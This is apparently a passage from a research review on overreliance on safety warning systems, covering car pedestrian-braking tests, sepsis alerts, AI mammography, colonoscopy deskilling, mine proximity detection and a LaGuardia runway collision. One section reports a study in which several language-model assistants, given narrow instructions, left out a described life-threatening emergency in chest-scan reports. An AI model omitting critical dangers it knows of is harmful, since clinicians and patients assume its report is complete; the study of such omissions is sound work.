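Honda and Mazda told Streetsblog that they would use the results to improve their systems, but neither named a specific fix. The closest thing to a retest is *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), in which AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested four other cars. AAA used a full set of fluorescent workwear with reflective material, whereas IIHS had put reflective strips on black clothing. AAA also recorded whether each car sounded a warning, which the IIHS results leave out. The night runs were again at 40 km/h with dipped headlights and no street lighting.

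| Car | Warned, ordinary clothes | Warned, workwear | Avoided dummy, ordinary clothes | Avoided dummy, workwear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honda Accord (2024) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

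By day, all four cars warned in every run, whatever the dummy wore. At night, one car stopped responding altogether when the dummy wore workwear. This failure is visible only in the separate rows, because the results in the bottom row hardly change with workwear and the number of avoided collisions even rises by one.

Each condition had only five runs. The Accord's three night warnings all came when the dummy wore ordinary clothes, but that would happen about one time in 12 if clothing made no difference. The effect of darkness when the dummy wore workwear is much more certain. The Accord warned in all five daytime runs and in none of the five at night, a split that would arise by chance about once in 250 times.

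Kidd and Spivey had not established whether fluorescent fabric behind the strips would restore the human shape. In AAA's test of the Accord, it apparently didn't. But the car was a 2024 model, which predates Honda's promise to improve, so the test can't show whether Honda has since solved the problem.

Some of the warnings also came too late to help a driver much. At 40 km/h, a car that brakes about as hard as these did needs a little over six metres to stop. The Accord's three night warnings came 6.9, 10.6 and 10.9 metres from the dummy, which would have left a driver at best 0.4 seconds to react. The Camry's came at 21 metres or more, leaving at least 1.3 seconds. Counting every alert as a success therefore overstates how well the Accord's warnings would protect anyone without automatic braking.

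Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reported that the braking systems failed to detect a test dummy about 40% of the time after dark. That figure is the share of runs in which the car hit the dummy when it wore ordinary clothes. The systems failed to warn the driver in 15% of those runs. Both figures are a large improvement on 2019, when AAA ran the same night test on earlier versions of the four models tested and got no warning in any of 16 runs.

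### What a good rating covers

Before the IIHS test, the institute had rated the Honda CR-V "advanced" for avoiding pedestrians at night. The dummies in the standard test behind that rating wear black shirts and blue trousers. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, told Streetsblog USA that carmakers do a great job of testing to the standards but that performance drops outside them.

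In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues describe research in which testers made small changes to familiar scenes, such as adding traffic cones or a parked car, or changing the pedestrian's clothes. Some cars that had scored highly on the original scene then intervened far less. Euro NCAP, Europe's car-rating programme, therefore uses a wider range of speeds and impact points in its 2026 ratings, and adds controlled departures from the standard set-up, which it calls robustness layers.

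The incentive is still modest, because the robustness layers carry only about 10% of the points in the frontal collision tests. The standard range of conditions carries about 80%, and harder conditions carry the other 10%. Euro NCAP checks some layers on the track, such as a change in the pedestrian's speed, but it relies on the carmaker's own field data for clothing. For rain, fog and low sun, the carmaker has to show that the function remains available, which doesn't establish how many people it still detects.

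Some of this caution is justified, because a rating has to give the same result at different laboratories and fog is hard to reproduce. Palao and colleagues present 2026 as a first step, with more planned for 2029. In the meantime, a buyer will learn little from the overall score about a night-shift road worker's chances.

### A sepsis alert in other hospitals

Hospital software faces a similar test when it is used on patients outside the group its developers studied. Hundreds of American hospitals use a model from the medical-records company Epic Systems to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. Epic released the first version in 2018. An outside validation by Andrew Wong and others in 2021, and several later ones, found that it poorly distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotics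 as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across the four health systems, the new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version.

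Epic's own figures for the new version had been 0.83 to 0.86, so they held up well. But *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally did worse in outside tests than the company had reported, and their performance varied more.

How many patients an alert misses depends on its threshold, so a nurse can't work it out from the AUC. To make the comparison fair, Wong and colleagues set a threshold for each health system at which the alert would catch 60% of cases. The threshold was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, its alerts would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, and nobody on the ward could have told from the screen.

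At the 60% setting, 98% of Michigan patients without an alert did not develop sepsis, compared with about 96% of all patients in the analysis. A patient without an alert therefore had a risk of about 2%, rather than about 4%, which is useful to know but far from a reason to stop checking.

The average also hides differences between units of the same hospital. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the second version on their own hospitals' records and ran it without showing staff the scores. Its AUC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly everyone in intensive care is very ill, which probably makes the patients with sepsis harder to pick out.

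Dutta and colleagues then counted only the model's scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a common step when someone suspects sepsis. The AUC over the whole hospital stay fell from 0.89 to 0.75. If the model depends this much on what doctors already suspect, it will do worst for the patients who need it most, those whose doctors have noticed nothing. Wong and colleagues made a similar comparison but found a fall of only 0.01 to 0.03. They moved the time of onset back to the doctor's first action, whereas Dutta and colleagues removed the later scores, so the two comparisons may not measure quite the same thing.

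### Assistants that leave out what they could report

A language-model assistant can have the information it needs about a danger and still not mention it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* tested this in June 2026 with 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each described a small growth in the lung (a nodule) and a life-threatening condition, such as air trapped in the chest and pressing on the lung and heart. When the prompt asked for all clinically significant findings, the four models in the main test reported the life-threatening condition almost every time.

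When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the emergency in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of them ever mentioned the emergency. That last result is mostly obedience to the instruction, but a doctor who asks for a work-up of a nodule might well assume that the assistant would also mention a collapsing lung. The doctor would have little reason to suspect an omission, since GPT-4o completed the requested work-up in 88% of cases.

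Larger models did not reliably do better. In 24 of the scenarios, GPT-5 never reported the emergency under either narrow instruction, although so many of its answers came back empty that only nine comparisons remained for the work-up prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 83% to 96%, and still managed 96% when the prompt forbade any other finding and threatened to count one as a failure. The difference seems to depend more on how each company trains its models than on their size. (All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.)

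Answer length may also matter. A single question about the nodule cut reporting from 100% to nearly zero and produced the shortest answers. With three questions, the answers were longer and Claude Haiku 4.5's reporting rate rose back to 88%, while the OpenAI models' rate stayed at zero.

These scenarios described the emergency in words, so they tested whether a model would report a danger, not whether it could detect one. A second experiment came closer to testing detection by asking models to count the ribs in chest images with a yellow star or a faint disc pasted over the lung. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, though it nearly always did when asked to describe everything. The result may not hold for tumours, and it relied on other language models to grade the responses. The models left out less in a set of driving scenarios with more obvious hazards.

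The paper also cites earlier work in which chatbots answering patients' questions omitted information that physicians considered critical. Patients are less able than radiologists to catch such omissions, because a radiologist can look at the scan again.

### Why a system is silent, and whether it could report this

The silent systems in these tests had different causes, and some of them would be much easier to announce than others.

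As far as the tests show, nothing in the Honda or the Mazda was broken when it hit the dummy wearing reflective strips. AAA checked that its cars had no fault lights on before testing them. A car that fails to recognise a person has no record of the miss, so it can't report it. It could still report some of the conditions that make a miss more likely. For example, it could show a message that pedestrian detection is less sensitive in the dark whenever its headlights are on, which would need no new sensor. To show a similar message about reflective strips, it would have to recognise the person wearing them, which it can't do.

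**A missing input.** In the first hour after a patient arrives, Epic's second model gives no reliable score without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count, so Wong and colleagues left them out. If the alert caught 60% of the remaining cases and none of these, it would catch only about 42% of all sepsis there. (The loss may be smaller in practice, because staff in an emergency department are already examining new arrivals.)

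Software can easily detect that a blood count is missing and could display "no score yet" to show the gap. Filling in a normal value hides the gap. In Dutta and colleagues' version, a patient with no record of oxygen treatment was assumed to be breathing room air. This is usually a sensible guess, but if a nurse has started oxygen and not yet entered it, the model will score the patient as healthier than they are, and the score will look as complete as any other.

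**A threshold or mute setting that cuts nuisance alarms can also make a system miss danger.** Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second model without local training, at Epic's suggested starting threshold. The model alerted before 62% of 1,049 sepsis cases and gave about six false alerts for every true one. To spare their staff, many hospitals mute the alert for some hours after it goes off.

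Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting further alerts about a patient for eight hours after each alert. They judged the score hour by hour, which is stricter than using each patient's highest score, and found that muting lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53. They think that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, muted alerts that would have come closer to its onset. The result probably exaggerates the danger, since staff would already have had one alert about each of those patients. It still shows how a setting that makes the ward quieter can block alerts when they are most needed.

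This kind of silence is the easiest to report because the software has calculated a high score and withheld the alert, so it could display "muted until 15:00" beside the patient's name. It can't display how many patients a given threshold misses, because the hospital has to count those patients from later diagnoses.

Models that omitted the emergency under a narrow instruction could report it when the prompt was broader, so the information was available. A closing line such as "I have assessed only the nodule" would tell the reader that nothing else was assessed, while still following the user's instruction. A second model with a broader instruction could also check the report. In the June 2026 experiments, a model that looked for anything critical missing from a report caught the emergency in all 24 cases and raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases without an emergency.

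There is little direct evidence on unannounced updates to warning systems. Palao and colleagues warn that a car's performance may change over time through continuous learning and updates, but they give no measurements. The hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study show how such a change might look to staff. When they moved from the first sepsis model to the second, the only change in the workflow was which model triggered the alerts. The new model was better, but a nurse who had learned how the old one behaved would have had to learn the new one from scratch.

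A nurse can't learn from a version number which patients the new version misses. The hospitals kept the old model running in the background so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. Without such a comparison, even the people who install an update may not know what it has changed.

### Confidence from easy conditions

Drivers form their opinion of a car's warnings mostly in everyday driving. Suppose a driver meets 900 pedestrians by day and 100 at night, and the car would warn of everyone by day but only 60% at night, the Accord's nighttime rate for pedestrians in ordinary clothes. Its overall sensitivity would be 96%. A driver who relied on that figure at night would expect the car to miss 4 pedestrians in 100, but it would miss 40. If the pedestrians at night wore workwear and AAA's five runs were typical, it would miss all of them.

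Palao and colleagues argue that unpredictable behaviour undermines trust in these systems. It probably does when people notice it, but several film readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study did not. An attentive driver usually brakes before the car would need to warn, and so doesn't learn whether it would have warned. A driver may have to judge the system only by a few correct warnings in daylight and a good rating from a test with a dummy in dark clothes.

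AAA tested cars, not drivers, so its results can't show how much a car's good performance by day makes people look less carefully at night. The sepsis alert may have a similar effect on a nurse who learns to rely on it in the emergency department and then moves to intensive care, where it is less accurate. To measure any such effect, researchers would have to follow the same people from easy conditions into hard ones and compare how often they check for danger themselves.

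## Field studies and surveys of systems in use

Field studies follow people who use warning systems on ordinary roads, hospital wards and worksites, where the dangers are real and researchers don't stage the failures. Studies that count crashes or missed diseases mostly find that people are safer with the systems. It is harder to tell whether users check for danger themselves less often, because researchers usually ask people about their habits instead of watching them.

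### Fewer crashes, but not on dark roads

Cars with automatic emergency braking, which normally warns the driver before it brakes, run into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars without it, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). In newer models, the reduction reaches 52%. MITRE, a research organisation that analyses data for a partnership of carmakers and the American road-safety regulator, matched carmakers' equipment records with police reports, covering 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. It found a reduction of up to 60% in rear-end crashes with injuries.

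These figures combine the effect of the warning with that of the brakes, which work even if the driver has stopped paying attention. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS separated the two in a 2017 study of police-reported crashes. Cars with only a forward collision warning had 27% fewer rear-end crashes than the same models without it, and cars with both a warning and automatic braking had 50% fewer. A warning alone helped on average, despite any complacency it caused, but much of the benefit of current systems doesn't depend on the driver.

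Cicchino later found the same 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes for cars that detect pedestrians and brake for them, and a 30% reduction in pedestrian crashes with injuries, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022). She used nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes to compare identical models from 2017 to 2020 with and without the system, allowing for headlight quality and for drivers' age, gender and other characteristics.

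Buyers who pay extra for a safety system may already be more careful drivers. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* therefore also compares pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system can't affect. If owners of equipped cars simply drove less, both types would fall. The comparison can't remove every difference between drivers, since some may be unusually careful around pedestrians in particular.

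For nearly 650 of the crashes, Cicchino also knew the lighting, the speed limit and what the car was doing.

| Condition | Odds of a pedestrian crash with the system |
| --- | --- |
| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | 33% lower |
| Night, no lighting | No difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less | 32% lower |
| Speed limit of 30–35 mph (48–56 km/h) | 34% lower |
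| Speed limit of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | No reduction |
| Car turning | No reduction |

The result for unlit roads is the closest the crash data come to a test of overreliance. IIHS's own track tests suggest that many of these systems detected pedestrians poorly in the dark. If drivers had come to rely on the car to detect pedestrians, those with the system should have hit more people on unlit roads than those without it, but Cicchino found no sign of this.

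That is mildly reassuring, but the numbers are small. If about 100 of the 650 crashes happened on unlit roads, and half of those involved cars with the system, the margin of error would run from about a third fewer crashes to about 50% more. Drivers may also rely on pedestrian braking less than on a warning they hear every day, because most have probably never felt it work.

An average benefit can hide what happens on dark roads, especially to the people most likely to die there. IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022) reports that more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads. Suppose such roads account for 15% of all pedestrian crashes and 36% of fatal ones, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents a third of the crashes everywhere else.

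| | Fewer crashes overall | Fewer deaths overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers on unlit roads are as careful as before | 28% | 21% |
| Drivers on unlit roads hit 20% more people than before | 25% | 14% |

An analyst who saw only the overall crash rate would hardly notice the difference between the two rows. The system in the second row would still look like a success, even though it had made unlit roads more dangerous and failed to save a third of the lives it could have saved.

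MITRE found 9% fewer frontal crashes with "non-motorists", a much smaller reduction than Cicchino found for pedestrians. The two figures may both be right, because "non-motorists" is a wider category than pedestrians and the studies covered different cars and used different methods. Both figures combine crashes on lit and unlit roads.

Newer cars probably do better at night, as AAA's track tests suggested, but Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that performance still varies a lot between models. Crash statistics take years to reflect these changes because researchers need data from enough crashes involving the new cars.

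### A trial with 106,000 women

Cicchino had to compare people who had chosen different cars, but researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their screening mammograms read with or without AI, so the two groups should be similar in age, cancer risk and other relevant factors. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results.

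In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Each group had about 53,000 women.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
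| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Sensitivity here is that of the whole screening process, including the radiologists. It rose with no increase in false alarms. Interim results had also shown that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The 6.7-point rise in sensitivity may overstate how many dangerous cancers the AI helped catch. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI, but only 11 fewer women were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have appeared later, and others might never have caused harm. If screening had found only 11 more cancers instead of 76, sensitivity would have risen to about 77%.

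The row for cancers diagnosed between screenings is the more important one for overreliance. If radiologists dismissed tumours because the AI had given a low score, many of those tumours would be counted there. The total did not rise, so any such harm was no greater than the benefit elsewhere.

The trial's result is consistent with the reader experiments, in which radiologists missed far more of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked. Suppose the AI marks 90 cancers out of 100, and radiologists' sensitivity on the other ten falls from 71% to 39%, as it did in Taib and colleagues' experiment. They would miss about three more cancers. If their sensitivity on the 90 marked cancers rose by four percentage points, they would find nearly four more, and the trial would show a benefit even though the women with unmarked cancers were worse off.

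The trial also can't show what would happen if the AI stopped working well without anyone noticing. For most women, the AI had replaced a second radiologist, so during such a failure only one radiologist would read their mammograms, and that radiologist would see a misleadingly low score.

### Alerts that call the team themselves

Some hospitals have removed a step between alert and treatment. In a study by Nahass and colleagues, an AI system summoned the rapid response team without waiting for a nurse to do it. These clinicians rush to patients whose condition is getting worse. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) reports fewer deaths among inpatients and more calls to the team.

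The study found an association, so its evidence is weaker than that of the Swedish trial, which used random assignment. Deaths in a hospital can also fall because it has hired more staff or admitted patients who are less seriously ill. How well the study rules out such causes depends on how similar the compared patients were.

If the alerts did save lives, they probably did so by removing a step at which people fail. The alert summons the team directly, so a nurse who is busy or tired of false alarms can't overlook it. In the joint miss rate, this lowers *a*, the miss rate after an alert, but does not change the miss rate for patients without an alert.

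The software could even make things worse for patients it misses, because nurses who know that it calls the team may hesitate to call the team themselves when it has not. A rise in total calls could hide this, because automatic calls might increase by more than nurses' own calls fell. A hospital could check by separately counting nurses' calls for patients with no alert, before and after the system is introduced.

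### When doctors work without the AI again

People who have used a warning system for a while may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the same video and outlines anything that looks like an adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. Doctors then did some colonoscopies with AI and some without. The researchers mainly compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

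| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the introduction, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

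Doctors found adenomas more often before they had any AI than after it was introduced. A hospital that looked only at the later period would miss this decline and see only that AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. If AI caused the decline, the hospital would be measuring the software's benefit against an unaided detection rate that the software had lowered.

Randomised trials can have the same problem. When the same doctors examine both groups of patients, any loss of skill lowers detection in the group without AI and makes the AI look more useful than it is. The theory section's break-even condition also treats *h*, the miss rate of people working unaided, as fixed. If *h* rises with use, a buyer needs to know what it was before people started using the system.

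Other changes between the two periods could explain the Polish result. Colonoscopies rose by 74%, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed. Patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas, for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The last row of the table fits these explanations well, because a heavier workload or healthier patients would lower detection with AI too. It also fits a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for.

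Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose an ability built over thousands of procedures. They may instead have grown used to waiting for the outline to appear, and searched less actively even when they knew it wouldn't appear. That change of habit would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

A more convincing study would also cover the same months at hospitals that had not yet introduced the software, and record how long doctors spent on each examination. If detection fell only at hospitals using the software, and examinations there had not become shorter, workload and changes over time would no longer be good explanations for the drop.

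The doctors in this study knew when they had no AI, so their situation was closer to an announced outage than to a silent failure.

### What drivers say about looking

Drivers with a blind-spot warning, which lights up when another vehicle is alongside, are supposed to look over their shoulder as well. University of Iowa researchers surveyed owners of recent cars for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. About a quarter of those with blind-spot or rear cross-traffic warnings said they felt comfortable relying on the system without looking (McDonald, Carney and McGehee, *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, 2018).

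Nearly 80% of the owners with blind-spot warnings did not know the system's limits or misunderstood them. Some believed that it could reliably detect cyclists or vehicles overtaking at high speed. A driver who believes this and doesn't look is overrelying on the system in the situations where it is weakest.

Blind-spot warnings seem to prevent crashes. In a 2018 study of police reports, Cicchino found 14% fewer lane-change crashes in cars that had them. The warnings may help drivers who look but occasionally miss something more than they harm drivers who have stopped looking. Or they may not harm the second group at all, because those drivers hardly looked before they had the warnings.

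The survey can't establish whether drivers look before changing lanes. Some may feel comfortable without looking but look anyway out of habit, and others will say they always look because they know they should. To find out, researchers would have to film the same drivers' heads during lane changes and compare the footage with their answers.

*Understanding Is Key* compares railway staff's reported trust in an automated control system with their observed use of it. It notes that almost all the experiments linking trust to use took place in laboratories.

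### Nurses' habits and nurses' records

Since September 2024, an AI system at a Romanian hospital has scored adult inpatients for signs of deterioration and sent alerts to the nursing station. In *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues (2026) compared what nurses there said with what they recorded. They gave a questionnaire to 87 nurses who respond to the alerts. Auditors then examined the records of ten alerts for each nurse, all from the three months before the questionnaire.

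The hospital's five rules for using the system require nurses, among other things, to document that a person verified the AI's output before acting on it and to report any output that seems implausible. In 76% of the 870 cases, nurses followed every rule that applied, but only 44 of the 87 nurses did so in all ten of their cases.

Tănase and colleagues sorted the nurses into a more engaged group and a less engaged one using six yes-or-no indicators, including questionnaire statements such as whether a nurse routinely reports implausible alerts.

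| | Passed the audit | Failed the audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More engaged group | 19 | 8 |
| Less engaged group | 25 | 35 |

The grouping was somewhat related to the audit results, but a manager who relied on it would misjudge 33 of the 87 nurses. Even this figure may overstate the questionnaire's accuracy, because two of the six indicators concern the same habits that the auditors checked. However, the audit was so strict that a nurse could fail it for a single missing entry.

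Neither measure shows whether nurses looked at their patients. A nurse can write "verified" after a glance at the screen, or examine the patient thoroughly and forget to write it down. One rule is to record the software's version number, which matters for an investigation but is weak evidence of vigilance.

Knowledge of the rules was the best predictor of following them. The odds of passing the audit were about five times as high for each extra ten points on a 100-point test of legal knowledge. This is partly because the test and the audit drew on the same rules, and conscientious nurses may do well at both. The number of alerts nurses had handled made no clear difference, so there was no sign that frequent users kept worse records.

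A more serious limitation for studying overreliance is that the auditors chose their cases from the system's log of alerts. The sample could not include patients who deteriorated without an alert, so the audit could provide some evidence about compliance but none about reliance.

### Miners who doubt the system and may still overrely on it

Coal haulers in American mines pose a danger to workers much like that of forklifts. A proximity detection system on the hauler sounds an alert and slows or stops the machine when a tag worn by a miner comes too close. The system uses electromagnetic fields, not AI. Researchers at NIOSH, the US government's institute for workplace safety, interviewed miners at seven mines that had tried it.

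Swanson, Bellanca and Helton (2019), in *Automated Systems and Trust*, asked 208 miners how confident they were that the system would prevent a collision, from 0 (never) to 10 (always). The average was 6.57, and it barely differed between miners with less than one year's experience of the system (6.60), one to two years (6.52) and more than three years (6.57). One would expect this if people rarely learn about misses, although a one-time survey can't show how anyone's trust changed.

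Miners' trust in the systems differed clearly only between mines, averaging 8.04 at one mine and 5.66 at another. Age, training and make of system had no significant effect. Swanson and colleagues call the difference between these two mines small, but their averages and spreads imply a gap of about one standard deviation, which is usually considered large. The systems may have worked better at some mines, or supervisors may have spoken of them more favourably. If supervisors did influence miners, trust partly reflects what miners hear from other people.

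The miners had good reasons to doubt the proximity detection systems. *Mineworkers' Perceptions of Mobile Proximity Detection Systems* (Bellanca, Swanson and colleagues, 2019) describes unnecessary shutdowns that happened anywhere from once a day to 15 times during a single cut of coal. More than 80% of the miners said the system made it harder to work near the machines.

Some workers worried that colleagues relied too much on the system, which detects people wearing tags but does not stop one machine from hitting another. A hauler could therefore push a second vehicle into a miner standing behind it. Workers at many of the mines said they did not clearly understand what the system covered, and many described its functions incorrectly. A miner who rates the system only 6 out of 10 for false alarms can still rely on it completely to prevent collisions it was not designed for.

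In *If the Technology Fits* (Swanson and Bellanca, 2019), nine managers who had led the introduction of proximity detection systems at two mines were concerned about overreliance, but also said that miners tuned out the alarms. Some miners took off the belt holding their tag when they did heavy work and forgot to put it back on, so the machine could no longer detect them.

None of the three studies measured how close miners stood to the machines or how often they looked round, although the researchers watched some miners at work to help interpret the interviews. The clearest record of behaviour comes from the machine of a miner who died in 2017. Investigators found that he had activated the override on its detection system 87 times before the accident, and that overriding it was common practice at the mine. This was neglect of the system rather than overreliance, and asking about confidence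 would probably not have revealed it.

### Employers can overrely too

Safety experts normally rank protective measures by how little they depend on people behaving well. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by a barrier or guard, then rules and training, and finally equipment that each worker wears. EU-OSHA warned in 2022 that employers may come to rely on digital monitoring at the expense of measures higher on this list. They might skip a proper risk assessment, or collect data about a hazard and never fix it, while believing they had met their obligations.

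This form of overreliance can happen even when every worker is careful. In the theory section's example, drivers with an ordinary camera missed 112 of every 1,000 people behind their trucks, compared with 200 for drivers without one. A fenced walkway that kept 80% of those people away from the trucks would reduce the number missed to 40, even without a camera. An employer who buys the camera instead of the fence makes the yard safer, but leaves it much more dangerous than the fence would have.

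EU-OSHA based its analysis on 182 documents and 29 interviews. These can show that experts and worker representatives see this risk, but they don't measure how many employers rely too heavily on the systems. The agency also found very little robust evidence about how such systems affect workers. It repeated its warning about over-reliance in *Smart digital systems for better safety and health at work* (2025). By then the systems were fairly common. In a 2022 survey, 19% of workers said their workplace used digital devices to monitor noise, dust, gases or other hazardous substances.

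### Why misses seldom enter the data

A workplace usually learns about its warning system from the system's own log, which contains hits and false alarms but no misses. Staff may not report even the errors that the log contains. In the Romanian hospital, 61 nurses had at least one audited alert that looked implausible, for example because all the patient's vital signs were normal. Only 38 of them reported every such alert. A patient the system missed is harder to report because the nurse has no alert to complain about.

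Accident records have the opposite problem, because they include the misses that lead to an accident but not the ones a person catches in time. They also rarely show what the warning system did. A police report may record that a car hit a pedestrian but not whether a warning sounded or where the driver was looking. MITRE had to obtain equipment records from carmakers just to know which cars had the system.

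Researchers can count misses in breast screening, unlike in most settings, because a missed cancer usually grows until someone diagnoses it and can then be traced back to the screening. Gommers and colleagues counted misses this way. A missed adenoma may never be found, so Budzyń and colleagues had to infer misses from a fall in the number of adenomas detected.

Hospitals with deterioration alerts could start from the outcome, as breast screening does. They would identify every patient who had a cardiac arrest or an emergency transfer to intensive care without an alert, and look up when a nurse had last examined them. Comparing these patients with similar ones from before the system was introduced would show whether nurses now notice such deterioration later.

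A single hospital would struggle to measure whether nurses now notice more of the cases its system misses too late. Suppose 200 of its patients deteriorate each year and the system detects 80% of them, leaving 40 without an alert. If nurses used to notice 20% of such cases too late and now notice 30% too late, the number would rise from 8 to 12 a year, which could easily be chance. To detect the change reliably, the hospital would need about 300 such patients from each period, or more than seven years of records both before and after the system was introduced.

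## Accident and incident reports

After a major accident, investigators can usually establish whether a warning system gave an alert by downloading its log, replaying its display and interviewing the people who used it. They need more evidence to show that anyone had taken the absence of an alert to mean there was no danger.

To show reliance, investigators need to find that the user had another way to notice the danger, would ordinarily have used it, and didn't because they expected an alert. Users may admit this, or investigators may see it in their earlier habits. The best evidence would be that the user checked carefully whenever they knew the system was off and skipped the check when it was on. Without such evidence, the missing alert and the user's mistake may be a coincidence, since busy people overlook dangers with or without a warning system.

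### A fire truck on runway 4

On the night of 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and 39 other people went to hospital. The control tower's ASDE-X system tracks aircraft and vehicles on the ground and sounds an alarm when it predicts a conflict. It is conventional software, not AI, and it gave no alert that night.

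Funk (2026) reports in *NTSB says firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia collision* that the truck in the collision was leading a convoy of seven vehicles to another plane, whose crew had reported a strange smell. One of the two controllers in the tower was coordinating the emergency, so the other was directing both aircraft and ground vehicles by radio. Funk adds that delays had more than doubled the number of flights scheduled after 10 p.m.

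America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) set out the sequence of events a month later in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026). The table also includes the time of the first call to stop, which comes from AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026).

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 137 | The controller clears the plane to land. |
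| 33 | Red warning lights come on along the taxiway. The truck is standing 140 metres from the runway. |
| 20 | The controller clears the truck to cross. The plane is 40 metres up and 1,340 metres from the crossing. |
| 17 | The truck starts to move. |
| 9 | The controller tells the truck to stop. |
| 7 | The plane touches down. The truck has passed the line where vehicles must wait, at 39 km/h. |
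| 4 | The controller tells the truck to stop again. It is 30 metres from the runway, at 47 km/h. |
| 3 | The red lights go out. |
| 0 | The plane hits the truck at about 167 km/h. |

None of the seven vehicles had a transponder, a device that transmits a vehicle's identity and position, so ASDE-X had to track them by radar. They were so close together that their radar returns kept merging and separating. ASDE-X couldn't form a reliable track for any of them, so it didn't predict a collision with the plane. Nothing suggests that the system had broken down, and technicians had done its weekly maintenance the day before.

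The emergency made the danger harder for both the system and the controller to detect. It brought the trucks into a tight group, which made the radar less reliable, and it gave the controller more to do. In the theory section's terms, the system's and the controller's chances of missing the danger were probably correlated, so the alarm was a weaker safeguard that night than its average performance would suggest.

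The authorities knew about the weakness in general. In May 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had urged the 35 airports with such systems to put transponders on their vehicles, according to the Associated Press's *Seconds before LaGuardia crash, controller cleared the fire truck* (2026). LaGuardia's operator, the Port Authority, had started a trial at Newark airport that December. It is less clear what the controllers knew. Their display showed two targets for seven vehicles, so someone could have noticed the problem by counting them, but few people would do that during an emergency.

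### Whether the controller had relied on the alarm

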